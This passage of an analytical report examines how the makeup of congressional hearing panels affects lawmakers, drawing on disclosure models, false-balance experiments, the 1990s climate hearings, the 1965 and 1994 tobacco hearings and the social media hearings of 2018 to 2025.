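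Points on which an executive and a critic agree may become the lawmakers' agenda. Lawmakers expect the two to disagree, so they have reason to notice when both support the same thing. But the witnesses may have different motives. A critic may want licences to prevent harm, while a large company may want them because smaller rivals could not afford them. If agreement has this effect, remedies that both witnesses supported should appear in later bills more often than remedies that only one supported, including in bills from members who had shown no earlier interest.

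Lawmakers may also settle between the two witnesses' positions. Suppose a company offers to report serious accidents within 30 days and a critic asks for 24 hours. A bill that allows a week would be consistent with a compromise, but lawmakers could have chosen a week for many other reasons. Better evidence would be a pattern across many hearings in which deadlines were shorter when critics asked for faster reporting. Bills that copied one side's number, or took a number from an existing law, would be evidence against it. If lawmakers split the difference, both witnesses have a reason to take a more extreme position than they hold.

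Views that neither witness holds may drop out of the discussion. Researchers can test this by listing the remedies proposed in written statements from groups that did not testify and checking whether members asked about them. If members ignored a remedy after hearing two witnesses but discussed it when a third witness supported it, the narrow panel was probably part of the reason. If members often raised such remedies themselves, the panel's effect would be weak. A hearing with an executive and a critic may cover more remedies than one with an executive alone, but fewer than one with six varied witnesses.

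Finally, the press and the committee may focus mostly on the executive. Researchers can measure the questions, speaking time and news mentions that each witness gets. A critic who gets much less than an equal share may still gain from the pairing, so researchers also need to compare the critic's total coverage. For example, a critic mentioned in a fifth of 200 articles appears in 40, which is more than the critic would get as the only witness at a hearing that produced ten articles.

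### When opposing witnesses inform lawmakers

The opposing advocates in Park's model could only make recommendations, but economists have also studied cases where each side can present facts.

If witnesses can hide facts but cannot fake them, a sceptical, well-informed listener may need only one witness. A company with good test results would show them, so a listener who knows that results exist can assume that hidden ones are bad. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that competition between witnesses is not generally enough to inform a listener who lacks this knowledge or scepticism, but it can be if the witnesses' interests are sufficiently opposed. A fact that hurts one side then helps the other, so one of them has a reason to reveal it.

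This can work at a hearing only if lawmakers can check the facts and the witness who would benefit from a fact has it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) examines the earlier question of who will make the effort to find the facts.

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) uses the example of a decision maker who can choose policy A, policy B or the status quo. Evidence may exist for either policy, but searching for it takes effort, and the decision maker can reward searchers only according to the final decision. If one person searches on both sides and finds evidence for A and for B, the two cancel out and the status quo remains, as if they had found nothing. So after finding the first piece, they have little reason to look for the second. It is easier to motivate two advocates who each gain if their own policy wins.

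Each advocate still needs enough to gain. If a search finds evidence with probability x, an advocate wins only when they find something and their opponent does not, which has probability x(1 − x). If a search costs K, it is worthwhile only if winning is worth at least:

K / (x(1 − x))

With x = 0.5 and a search that costs $100,000, winning has to be worth $400,000 to each advocate. A company facing an expensive rule easily has that much at stake, but a professor who would gain little from the rule does not, and may not have $100,000 to spend. The argument for opposing advocates therefore depends on the two sides having roughly comparable resources and stakes, since otherwise the critic may offer lawmakers only opinions while the company presents evidence.

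Some later models give more optimistic results. In a 2011 working paper, Gentzkow and Kamenica show that adding competing persuaders, or making their interests less aligned, cannot reduce the information they reveal. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, find that the full truth usually comes out when one side's gain is the other's loss. In both models, however, persuaders can choose what evidence to produce. At a hearing, that would mean the critic could run any test that might embarrass the company, which is impossible without access to the company's systems.

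The format of a hearing may help. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) makes a case for consulting people with opposed interests publicly and one after the other, when they can lie but would face some penalty for lying. On a paired panel, the second witness speaks only minutes after the first, so they can dispute an argument but have no time to research a surprising claim. All of these results come from mathematical models, not from observing hearings.

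### When only the company has the data

An example shows what happens if the critic has no evidence. Before a hearing, lawmakers think a product is equally likely to be safe or harmful. There is a 50% chance that the company has tested it, and a test always gives the right answer. The company will reveal a good result and hide a bad one, but cannot fake a result. The critic wants strict rules and has not been able to test the product.

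At the hearing, the company says it has no results to share. Of 100 such products, 50 would be safe. The company would have tested 25 of the safe ones and announced the results. It would stay silent about the other 25 safe products and all 50 harmful ones, whether it had tested them or not. So only 25 of the 75 products it is silent about are safe, and the chance that this one is safe falls from 50% to 33%.

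Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give a general formula for what silence implies when a witness may have no information. If p is the chance that the company has tested the product, the formula in this simple case becomes:

(1 − p) / (2 − p)

The answer depends heavily on what lawmakers believe about the witnesses:

| What lawmakers assume | Chance that the product is safe, after the company's silence |
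|---|---|
| Silence tells them nothing | 50% |
| The company had a 50% chance of having tested it | 33% |
| The company had a 90% chance of having tested it | 9% |
| The company had a 50% chance, and the critic separately had an 80% chance | 71% |

The critic can help by showing that the company must have run tests, for instance by citing a technical paper by the company's own engineers. That could move lawmakers from the second row of the table to the third. Marcus did something similar in May 2023 when he pointed out that Altman presumably knew what was in GPT-4's training data. The critic cannot supply the missing result, however, and calling the product dangerous will not help, since this critic would say so about any product.

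In the last row, lawmakers wrongly believe the critic probably tested the product too. They expect the critic would have exposed 40 of the 50 harmful products, which leaves 10 harmful and 25 safe products on which both witnesses are silent. The critic's lack of evidence makes the product look safer than it did before the hearing. A paired panel can therefore mislead lawmakers if they assume that a critic who found nothing had a chance to look. They could avoid this by asking what each witness was able to examine.

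Executives may also be vague about what they know. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* discusses Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general, as a witness whose knowledge was hard to determine. When listeners are unsure what a witness knows, they can no longer treat silence as an admission.

A critic who might have evidence can also change what the executive reveals. In the model by Kartik and colleagues, the effect depends on whether revealing or hiding information is costly. If neither is, each witness reveals exactly what they would have revealed alone. If revealing it is costly, perhaps because it would help a competitor, adding a second witness makes the first reveal less. An executive with fairly good results would normally reveal them anyway to avoid suspicion. With an informed critic on the panel, the executive can stay silent and expect the critic to find nothing very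 damaging, which would also reduce suspicion. Lawmakers can end up worse off than if they had heard the executive alone.

If witnesses stand to lose something by hiding information, the result reverses and each encourages the other to reveal more. Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine that US regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of claims of death and injury. This suggests that a critic is more useful when the company already has a legal duty to report problems. Companies developing a brand new technology often have no such duty.

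### Equal seats and unequal evidence

False balance means presenting two sides as equals when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. A hearing can do this unintentionally. If 95 of 100 experts agree but each party invites one expert who supports its position, the panel looks evenly divided.

The experimental evidence comes from people reading short comments, not from lawmakers at hearings. *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested whether people overestimate disagreement even when they know how many experts are on each side. In three experiments, Americans recruited online estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films. Critics mostly liked five of the films and were divided on the other five. Every participant saw how many reviews were positive, mixed and negative. One group also read excerpts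 from the most positive and the most negative review of each film, labelled as such.

People who read the paired excerpts distinguished less sharply between the good films and the mediocre ones than people who saw only the counts. The effect was small to moderate, at 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations in the three experiments. It was largest when Koehler made people rate each excerpt, which forced them to read it. In that experiment, people who saw the excerpts gave the good films an average estimate of 84 out of 100, while people who saw only the counts gave them 89. Both groups gave the mediocre films about 54. The paired excerpts made the estimates clearly less accurate in only one of the three experiments.

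Koehler's fourth experiment is closer to policy. He showed each of 393 people one of four statements about economics, with the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The economists largely agreed on two. For example, 93% thought that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than measures such as fuel economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. They were divided on the other two. On whether a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 38% agreed that it would and 36% disagreed.

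About half of the participants also read one comment from each side. When the economists strongly agreed on a statement, these participants perceived less consensus than the others did and were less inclined to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference when the economists were divided.

The order of the comments may matter too. People were more likely to think there was enough agreement to guide policy when the economist who supported the statement came first (3.25 versus 2.87 on a five-point scale). A chair might produce the same effect by setting the order of witnesses. But the order made no clear difference to how much agreement people perceived, so this one result may be a coincidence.

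Koehler suggests that two opposing comments may pull people's judgements towards the midpoint. If so, lawmakers might settle on a position between those of two opposing witnesses for the same reason. But he did not test that explanation, and his participants were estimating what experts thought, not choosing a policy.

The effect could be stronger or weaker at a hearing. Koehler expects a video of two experts debating to distort perceptions more than written comments would, and a hearing resembles such a video. But he also expects that people with strong opinions may more easily dismiss an expert they disagree with, and many lawmakers have strong opinions. His experiments did not cover scientific subjects, and he describes earlier research on those subjects as somewhat thin and partly mixed. Northwestern University (2022) has since reported a study in which false balance led audiences to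 doubt the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change.

### Climate witnesses in the 1990s

In *Defeating Kyoto*, McCright and Dunlap (2003) found 37 congressional hearings between 1990 and 1997 that were mainly about global warming, and classified the 287 testimonies by the witness's affiliation.

| Type of witness | Testimonies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators of government agencies and programmes | 104 | 36.2% |
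| Natural scientists outside the other groups | 80 | 27.9% |
| Industry representatives, conservative think tank fellows and five climate sceptics | 60 | 20.9% |
| Environmental organisations | 24 | 8.4% |

The five sceptics were scientists who publicly disputed the growing consensus on human-caused warming. Four held positions at conservative think tanks. Until 1994, other natural scientists greatly outnumbered them at hearings. From 1995 to 1997, the two groups testified about equally often, although the sceptics were a small minority of climate scientists.

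McCright and Dunlap attribute this mainly to the Republican victory in the 1994 elections, which gave the party control of witness lists from January 1995. Their own counts complicate this explanation. The five sceptics testified seven times in the five years before the change and six times in the three years after it, a modest rise in their yearly rate. Testimonies by other scientists fell from 34 in 1992 to one in 1997. The sceptics' share of scientific testimony had already risen to 25% in 1994, when Democrats still controlled both chambers.

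By 1997, industry representatives and their allies gave 14 of the 26 testimonies, but only one of the 14 came from a sceptic. Countries were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions, so committees may have wanted to hear more about its costs. Business witnesses could reasonably discuss those costs without disputing the science.

At a 1995 House hearing on damage to the ozone layer, the Democrat Lynn Rivers asked the Republican John Doolittle which peer-reviewed studies supported his doubts. Doolittle replied that he would not get involved in "a mumbo-jumbo of peer-reviewed documents" and pointed to one of the five sceptics, who was about to testify.

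McCright and Dunlap also compared how often seven large newspapers cited the sceptics and five leading climate scientists. In 1990, 33 articles cited at least one of the leading scientists and 10 cited a sceptic. In 1996 and 1997 the numbers were about equal. Reporters may have followed the hearings, but the same campaign by think tanks may also have influenced both the hearings and the press coverage, since the think tanks also held press conferences and supplied experts to journalists.

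According to McCright and Dunlap, the conservative movement and its Republican allies moved the debate in Congress from what to do about global warming to whether it was a problem. They argue that this helped keep the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol. The witness counts are good evidence that the mix of witnesses changed, but much weaker evidence that the change affected policy. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any treaty that exempted developing countries from cuts or would seriously harm the American economy. A senator could fully accept the science and still vote for that resolution. McCright and Dunlap also mention other causes, including lobbying by the fossil fuel industry and limited pressure from environmental groups.

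The study covers witnesses across whole hearings, not who sat together, so it does not directly measure the effect of pairing witnesses. It suggests that leaving out most of the experts can create false balance, as can adding a few dissenters.

### When the evidence is not settled

Critics of false balance need a standard for a balanced panel. For theirs, McCright and Dunlap could use reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and national science academies. They also distinguish "frontier" findings, which scientists still dispute, from "core" findings, which the field has accepted, and note that human-caused warming had been closer to the frontier about a decade earlier.

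A committee studying a new technology often has no comparable reports. If researchers sincerely disagree about how dangerous the technology will become or how many jobs it will replace, a panel of two people who disagree may represent the field accurately. Koehler's results partly support this view, since paired comments barely changed people's impressions when the economists were divided.

An unsettled subject can still include questions with clear answers. Perhaps nobody knows whether a type of product will cause serious harm in ten years, but the company knows whether its current version failed a safety test last month. If the executive and the critic present both questions as matters of opinion, lawmakers may treat the test result as something experts dispute rather than as a fact to demand from the company.

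Two opposing witnesses can also misrepresent a field in which many experts are undecided. One of the statements in Koehler's study that divided economists was that information technology and automation were a central reason for stagnant wages in the United States. Of the economists, 40% agreed, 24% disagreed and 35% were uncertain, but neither of the paired comments represented the uncertain group.

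## Tobacco hearings: industry scientists in the 1960s, executives under oath in 1994

In 1965 the tobacco industry sent doctors and statisticians to Congress to dispute the evidence that smoking caused disease. In 1994 a House subcommittee seated seven tobacco executives on a panel by themselves and asked them under oath what they believed about nicotine. Comparing the two kinds of panel is useful because both hearings dealt with the same industry, but the science, the law and public opinion had all changed greatly in the 29 years between them.

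### The 1964 report and the first hearings

In 1962 Luther Terry, the Surgeon General (the US government's leading public health doctor), set up a committee to review research on smoking. Klebe (1979), in *Actions of the Congress and the Federal Government on Smoking and Health*, a history written for the Congressional Research Service, explains how Terry chose the members. Health organisations, federal agencies and the tobacco industry reviewed a list of candidates, and each could veto any name without giving a reason. The organisers also ruled out anyone who had already taken a public position.

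The ten doctors and scientists whom Terry selected concluded in January 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The way he had chosen them made it hard to dismiss their conclusion as partisan. In a July 1963 memo, Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson, had warned that the industry would have to face the verdict of "a responsible and qualified group of previously non-committed scientists". *United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D* quotes the memo. Brandt, a Harvard historian, was an expert witness for the government in its later lawsuit against the industry.

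Terry's committee called for "appropriate remedial action" but did not propose any, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, acted first. A week after the report, it announced plans to require a health warning on every cigarette packet and advertisement, and it issued the final rule on 23 June 1964.

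The House Commerce Committee opened hearings on smoking the same day. After five days of testimony, its chair, Oren Harris, asked the FTC to delay the rule so that the committee could study the subject further, and the FTC agreed. The hearings gave the committee a reason to take the decision away from the FTC, and this didn't depend on the witnesses persuading anyone.

### The witnesses in 1965

The Senate Commerce Committee held eight days of hearings between 22 March and 2 April 1965, according to its official record, *Cigarette labeling and advertising* (1965). Terry, the FTC and health organisations supported warnings. The industry's main spokesman was Bowman Gray, the chairman of R.J. Reynolds. Industry testimony on the day he testified opposed any government action on labels or advertising. Gray said that if there had to be a caution notice, it should reflect the lack of "definitive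 clinical and laboratory scientific evidence" about smoking and health, in a passage reproduced by the Cry Wolf Project, which collects businesses' warnings about regulation.

The industry also presented witnesses who questioned the research, including Darrell Huff, the journalist who wrote the bestseller *How to Lie with Statistics*. Huff told the committee about the well-known correlation between storks and births. When the chair, Warren Magnuson, asked whether he thought the link between smoking and disease was as weak as that, Huff replied that the two seemed the same to him. The industry later paid Huff to write a book attacking the evidence on smoking, but it was never published.

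A few doubtful scientists could make the subject look unsettled without having to prove that cigarettes were safe, creating the same false balance that climate hearings later produced. In 1967 an R.J. Reynolds executive admitted privately that the industry had "little, if any, positive evidence" against the findings that smoking caused disease. Brandt quotes a 1968 memo in which one of the industry's public relations advisers wrote that the most important stories were those that cast doubt on this causal link.

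### How the industry found and paid its scientists

Earle Clements, a former senator from Kentucky, lobbied for the six largest cigarette makers and designed their strategy in Congress, according to EBSCO's *Federal Law Requires Cigarette Warning Labels*. In 1964, two visitors from Britain wrote a secret report on the American industry that described a high-level "policy committee" of lawyers. These lawyers had taken control of research on smoking and health and directed it towards fighting lawsuits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *British Paper Details U.S. Anti-Smoking Defense*, published when the report surfaced 32 years later.

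SourceWatch's wiki page *Tobacco Institute Committee of Counsel* summarises notes from one of the lawyers' meetings. The lawyers approved about $10,000 for a scientist's project on air pollution, which they had earlier expected to cost $3,000. They thought the project might bear on the data of Cuyler Hammond, whose large studies had linked smoking to early death. They also discussed a Swedish researcher who had testified before the Commerce Committee.

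In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, federal judge Kessler (2006) found that tobacco companies had broken civil racketeering law by deceiving the public about smoking. She wrote that the industry's lawyers identified "friendly" scientific witnesses, subsidised them with grants, paid them "enormous fees" and often hid their connection to the industry (quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*). The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* (2003) also accused the companies of often funding the same scientist through several sources. If so, a senator who learned of one grant could still have underestimated how much a witness depended on tobacco money.

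The clearest evidence about payment for testimony comes from later decades. In 1989 Charles Powers of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, defended the budget for its scientific witnesses, whom he called its "front line of defense" at hearings. According to PR Watch's *Big Tobacco's Covert Witness Program*, he told colleagues that scientists would not challenge the consensus on second-hand smoke "for love" and added, "It takes money." *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* describes how one professor, J. J. Boddewyn, agreed to testify to a parliamentary committee in New Zealand for $10,000 plus travel, including business-class flights.

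These figures do not show what a witness earned in 1965. A fee also does not prove that a scientist changed their opinion, because the industry could look for people who already had doubts. The committee would still have heard an unrepresentative group of scientists even if all of them were sincere.

### A mild warning with a price

The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act became law on 27 July 1965. It required every packet to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". It also barred federal, state and local authorities from requiring any other health statement on packets, or any health statement in advertisements until July 1969. The FTC's rule would have required warnings on packets and in advertisements. Several members of Congress urged President Johnson to veto the bill, complaining that it protected only the cigarette industry.

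Magnuson's bill included pre-emption, a ban on other warnings, before the hearings began, so the witnesses cannot have suggested it. The label's cautious "may be" resembles what Gray asked for, but two House bills introduced before he testified contained the same label, so he was probably not its source.

After the testimony, the committee made one significant change to Magnuson's original bill. It removed a requirement to print each brand's tar and nicotine content on the packet. The industry's witnesses may have contributed to that change, but its lobbyists could have won it in private.

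Other proposals failed. Maurine Neuberger, a Democratic senator, wanted warnings in advertisements and an end to advertising that made smoking attractive to children. Morris Udall, a Democratic congressman, wanted to bring smoking products under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces, but Congress did not do something similar until 44 years later.

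Members from tobacco states could also hold friendlier hearings. Klebe reports that in September 1978 the tobacco subcommittee of the House Agriculture Committee heard testimony that smoke in public places did not harm nonsmokers.

### Waxman's hearings in 1994

Investigating tobacco could be risky for a committee chair. In 1957 John Blatnik, a Democratic congressman, led hearings showing that the new filter cigarettes delivered about as much tar and nicotine as older brands. The House later took away his subcommittee. Mother Jones attributes this to the industry's power.

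Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, chaired the House subcommittee on health and the environment and had investigated tobacco for years. Witnesses at his 1985 hearing on smokeless tobacco included a bereaved mother and a survey researcher, according to *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning*. Congress required warnings on those products the following year. In 1994 he instead heard from the regulator, the companies and their former employees on separate days.

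On 25 March 1994, the FDA commissioner, David Kessler, testified that companies appeared to control the nicotine in their cigarettes in ways that kept smokers addicted. If they intended that effect, the FDA might be able to regulate nicotine as a drug. Kessler asked Congress for guidance because treating cigarettes like other unsafe drugs could mean removing them from sale.

On 14 April 1994, the heads of the seven largest American tobacco companies stood and took an oath. Ron Wyden, a Democratic member, asked each whether he believed nicotine was addictive, and all seven said they believed it was not.

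Two weeks later, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, who had worked for Philip Morris in the early 1980s, described experiments in which rats pressed levers to get nicotine. Philip Morris had closed their laboratory in 1984 and kept them from publishing the results.

The panel table compares these hearings with the one in 1965.

| Date | Main witnesses and their types | Type diversity | Remedies proposed | Legislation in the next twelve months |
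|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March–2 April 1965 | Federal officials, health organisations, a tobacco executive, doctors and statisticians recruited by the industry | Not scored, because affiliations hide which researchers the industry recruited | Warnings on packets and in advertisements; tar and nicotine figures; no law | Labelling Act signed in July 1965 |
| 25 March 1994 | David Kessler, a federal official | 0 | FDA regulation of nicotine, with guidance from Congress | No law on nicotine |
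| 14 April 1994 | Seven tobacco executives | 0 | None; the executives opposed FDA regulation | No law on nicotine |
| 28 April 1994 | DeNoble and Mele, former industry researchers | 0 | None; they described their research | No law on nicotine |

Each of the 1994 panels scores zero on its own, but the ten witnesses together (seven executives, two researchers and one official) score 0.46. The executives' panel alone would give the impression that Waxman had left out the other side. The 1965 hearing included a wider mix of witnesses over two weeks, but some who appeared independent had ties to the industry.

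Waxman also questioned people who had paid for the industry's science. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Defends Tobacco Research Group* (1994) reported that James Glenn, chairman of the industry-funded Council for Tobacco Research, admitted on 26 May that the council had acted as a "conduit" for grants to favoured scientists. He insisted that most researchers had complete scientific freedom.

### What happened after the hearings

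On 7 May 1994 the *New York Times* began publishing internal documents from Brown & Williamson, which showed that the company's executives had discussed nicotine's addictiveness since the 1960s. Martin Meehan, a Democratic congressman, later pressed the Justice Department to investigate whether the seven executives had committed perjury.

Perjury requires a statement that the speaker knows to be false, and the executives had testified only about their beliefs. They could also dispute the definition of addiction. Terry's committee had called smoking a habit rather than an addiction in 1964, and the Surgeon General did not declare nicotine addictive until 1988. Philip Morris told a drug abuse advisory committee in 1994 that addiction was largely a matter of opinion because scientists disagreed about what it meant, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*. The Justice Department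 ended its criminal investigation in 1999 without charging any of the seven with perjury.

Republicans won the House in November 1994, and Waxman lost his chairmanship. Thomas Bliley, whose Virginia district included a large Philip Morris factory, took over the full committee and ended its tobacco investigation. Democrats then had to pursue the subject in other ways. In August 1995 a House member had internal industry research printed in the Congressional Record (1995), the official transcript of debates. In February 1996 a senator asked the leaders of the Senate's labour and health committee for hearings on nicotine, according to the Congressional Record (1996).

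A change of chair had stopped the hearings for a time, but Bliley returned to the subject when Congress began to consider a national settlement of tobacco lawsuits. In December 1997 his committee released documents it had obtained from the industry. The Spokesman-Review counted 847 and reported that they showed a core group of lawyers coordinating the industry's defence.

The FDA had meanwhile acted without a new law. In August 1996 it issued a rule that treated nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it, and used its authority over drugs and devices to restrict sales and marketing to children. The tobacco companies sued to block the rule.

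The national settlement failed in the Senate in June 1998. That November the largest companies settled with 46 states instead, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and accept limits on their marketing. The settlement with the states also dissolved the Tobacco Institute, the Council for Tobacco Research and another research body, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* notes. The industry had used these organisations, among others, to find and fund its scientists.

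In March 2000 the Supreme Court struck down the FDA's rule by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that if the FDA had authority over cigarettes, it would have to ban them as unsafe. Because Congress had passed a series of tobacco laws since 1965 that left cigarettes on sale, the majority concluded that it could not have meant the FDA to have that authority. The mild labelling law of 1965 thus helped the industry defeat a much stricter rule 35 years later.

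Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in June 2009. Waxman, by then chair of the full Energy and Commerce Committee, sponsored the bill, and Philip Morris supported it. The House first passed it by 298 votes to 112, and the Senate by 79 to 17. The Act required prior approval for most new tobacco products. In May 2009, an appeals court had upheld the 2006 racketeering ruling, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

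### What the April 1994 hearing caused

Several important developments had begun before the seven tobacco executives testified under oath in 1994, so not all of these changes can be traced to their testimony.

| Development | Situation on 14 April 1994 | What the hearing may have added |
|---|---|---|
| FDA investigation | Under way; the FDA had announced in February that it might regulate nicotine | Sworn statements to compare with other evidence |
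| Private lawsuits | Lawyers had filed a huge class action in March | Publicity and quotable testimony |
| State lawsuits | Mississippi was preparing the first, which it filed in May | Publicity |
| Brown & Williamson leak | A former paralegal had already copied the documents | A reason for journalists and Congress to look for contradictions |
| DeNoble and Mele's testimony | Confidentiality agreements prevented it | Philip Morris's president agreed to release them |
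| Perjury investigation | Not yet possible | The sworn statements themselves |

The last two rows show the most direct effects. Without the hearing, DeNoble and Mele would probably have stayed silent for longer, and there would have been no sworn denials to investigate. The hearing's effect on the lawsuits is harder to judge, and litigation also had some influence on the hearing. Executives had already testified in a lawsuit on behalf of flight attendants, and *Brion Trial*, an archive page from FAMRI, a research foundation created by the case's settlement, reports that this testimony played a role in their appearance before Congress.

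The leaked documents may have mattered more than the hearing. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* credits research on internal industry documents, starting in 1995, with changing how health advocates dealt with tobacco companies. One such study, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), used documents from Congress as well as from an anonymous source and a former company officer.

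*Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*, a mid-1990s article in Science, mentions pressure on the industry from Congress, the FDA, lawsuits, former company scientists and the Justice Department at about the same time. Nobody can reliably say how much each contributed to the later results. The 2009 Act is the hardest to credit to the 1994 hearing, because it came 15 years later and followed a Supreme Court decision that left the FDA unable to regulate cigarettes without new legislation.

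### Whether contrary evidence made the denials matter

The press reported the executives' answers before DeNoble and Mele testified, so the initial coverage cannot have depended on the two scientists' testimony. Kessler's testimony in March may have contributed to that coverage, since it had given reporters a reason to pay attention to nicotine.

Contrary evidence mattered more to the later criminal investigation. Tobacco executives had denied the science to Congress before without facing one. SourceWatch's *Statement of Joseph F. Cullman, 3rd* records that in April 1969 Cullman, the head of Philip Morris, told a House committee there was "no biological or clinical proof" that smoking caused disease. Lawmakers already had the Surgeon General's findings, but Cullman could present his view as one side of a scientific dispute. By the summer of 1994, lawmakers also had evidence from inside the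 companies about what nicotine did and what executives knew.

The comparison is imperfect, because smoking was far more accepted in 1969 than in 1994. Despite the earlier denial, Congress passed a ban on cigarette advertising on television and radio within a year, partly because the companies had offered to give it up.

Holding the hearings on separate days may also have helped Waxman. The executives gave definite answers two weeks before DeNoble described his experiments, and they might have been vaguer if he had sat beside the president of Philip Morris. But separate days also meant that nobody could ask an executive to respond to DeNoble on the spot.

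But the order of the witnesses cannot explain everything. Philip Morris's argument to the drug abuse advisory committee met much the same contrary evidence that year, but it was not made by a row of chief executives under oath in front of television cameras, and few people remember it.

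## Social media hearings: executives, whistleblowers and parents

Since 2018, US senators have mostly questioned social media companies and their critics on separate days, as Waxman did with the tobacco industry. None of the five social media hearings in the panel table had a paired panel.

| Date | Witnesses and their types | Type diversity | Remedies proposed | Federal legislation in the next twelve months |
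|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook (executive) | 0 | Disclosure of who buys political adverts; users' consent before companies share their data | Privacy bills introduced; none passed |
| 5 October 2021 | Frances Haugen (former Facebook employee) | 0 | Access to data for researchers; an oversight agency; liability for algorithms; a higher minimum age | Kids Online Safety Act introduced and approved in committee |
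| 31 January 2024 | Five chief executives | 0 | Liability for child abuse images; the Kids Online Safety Act; parental approval through app stores | Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act; a law on reporting child exploitation passed |
| 9 April 2025 | Sarah Wynn-Williams (former Facebook employee) | 0 | Few; senators mainly wanted Zuckerberg to testify | Kids Online Safety Act reintroduced |
| 9 September 2025 | Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage (former Meta researchers) | 0 | The Kids Online Safety Act; a right to sue platforms | House passed its own version; a Senate committee approved another |

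Type diversity is zero every time, whether senators heard only the company or only its critics.

### Executives without critics

Zuckerberg testified in April 2018 before 44 senators from two committees. Facebook had estimated that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, might have improperly obtained data on as many as 87 million users. He apologized and listed new safeguards, but he offered little that senators could check and often promised that his team would send an answer later. He was the only witness, so contrary evidence had to come from the senators. Richard Blumenthal, for example, showed him the terms of service of the app that had collected the data, and Zuckerberg said he had not seen them before.

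Most of the questions were about what had gone wrong and how Facebook worked. Lindsey Graham asked Zuckerberg to send the committee proposed regulations, and Zuckerberg agreed. Senators would later similarly ask Altman for rules on AI. Congress passed no privacy law. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, but it had opened its investigation before Zuckerberg testified.

In January 2024 the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned five chief executives about the sexual exploitation of children online. It had subpoenaed Linda Yaccarino of X, Evan Spiegel of Snap and Jason Citron of Discord. X and Discord refused to accept the subpoenas on their executives' behalf, so the committee had the US Marshals Service deliver them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Shou Chew of TikTok came voluntarily.

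Bereaved parents sat behind the executives, holding photographs of their children. The committee showed a video of victims and parents at the start, but the families could not testify or answer the executives. Kristin Bride, whose son had died by suicide after online bullying, had testified to the same committee a year earlier, without the companies. In 2024 Josh Hawley pressed Zuckerberg to apologise, and Zuckerberg stood, turned round and told the families he was sorry for what they had been through. The apology led much of the news coverage, though senators learned nothing from it about how Meta's products worked. (Facebook had renamed itself Meta in 2021.)

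The executives testified mainly about their companies' safety efforts. Zuckerberg said that Meta had about 40,000 people working on safety and security, but that figure does not measure how safe its users were. Senators again had to supply the contrary evidence, including an internal email in which one of Zuckerberg's deputies had asked for more staff to work on users' well-being.

Senators asked about remedies more often than in 2018, because they now had bills to promote. Several asked the executives one by one whether they supported a particular bill. Spiegel and Yaccarino supported the Kids Online Safety Act, and the other three did not support it as written. Chris Coons asked whether any of them would back a bill to give researchers access to platform data. None did, and he asked the chair to record a "yawning silence". Such questions produce little analytical information, but they put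 each company's position on the record for other lawmakers to use.

### Haugen and the missing executive

Frances Haugen worked on political misinformation and then counter-espionage as a product manager at Facebook. Before leaving in 2021, she copied thousands of pages of internal documents, which she gave to the *Wall Street Journal*, Congress and the financial regulator. *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), the Senate Commerce Committee's printed record of her hearing, is a good source on how senators use an insider as a witness.

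Frances Haugen's evidence was mostly Facebook's own research. She testified that 5 to 6 percent of 14-year-olds admitted that they could not control their use of Instagram, which Facebook owns, and that it was harming their health or schoolwork. Facebook's staff had also found in tests that its algorithms could lead a new user from healthy recipes to content promoting anorexia. She blamed engagement-based ranking, which favours posts likely to get clicks, comments and shares.

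Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, had testified to the same subcommittee five days before Haugen. Nine of the 16 senators who questioned Haugen brought up that testimony. Ben Ray Luján, for instance, had asked Davis whether Facebook had ever gone ahead with a harmful change because it would increase growth, and she had said this was not her experience. Haugen replied that making people open a link before sharing it reduces misinformation, but that Facebook had put the growth from easy sharing first.

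This order helped Haugen, who could respond to Davis while Davis could not respond to her. Facebook had to object from outside the room. During the hearing, its spokesman Andy Stone pointed out online that Haugen had not worked on child safety or Instagram, which she had already told several senators. Marsha Blackburn, the ranking member, read his message aloud and invited him to testify under oath. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified two months later and proposed an industry body to set safety standards.

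About half of the 16 senators asked Haugen directly about laws or regulation, and most of the others concentrated on what Facebook had known. Three of them, John Thune, Ed Markey and Rick Scott, asked her about bills they had written themselves. She endorsed most of what senators put to her, but not everything:

- Markey's bill would have banned "like" counts for children. Haugen said that Facebook's research had found this did little to stop teenagers comparing themselves with others while comments remained.
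- Scott wanted companies to get users' consent before applying algorithms to them. Haugen worried that people would choose the more addictive option.
- Todd Young asked whether breaking up Facebook would help. Haugen opposed it, because each part would still have the same ranking problem.

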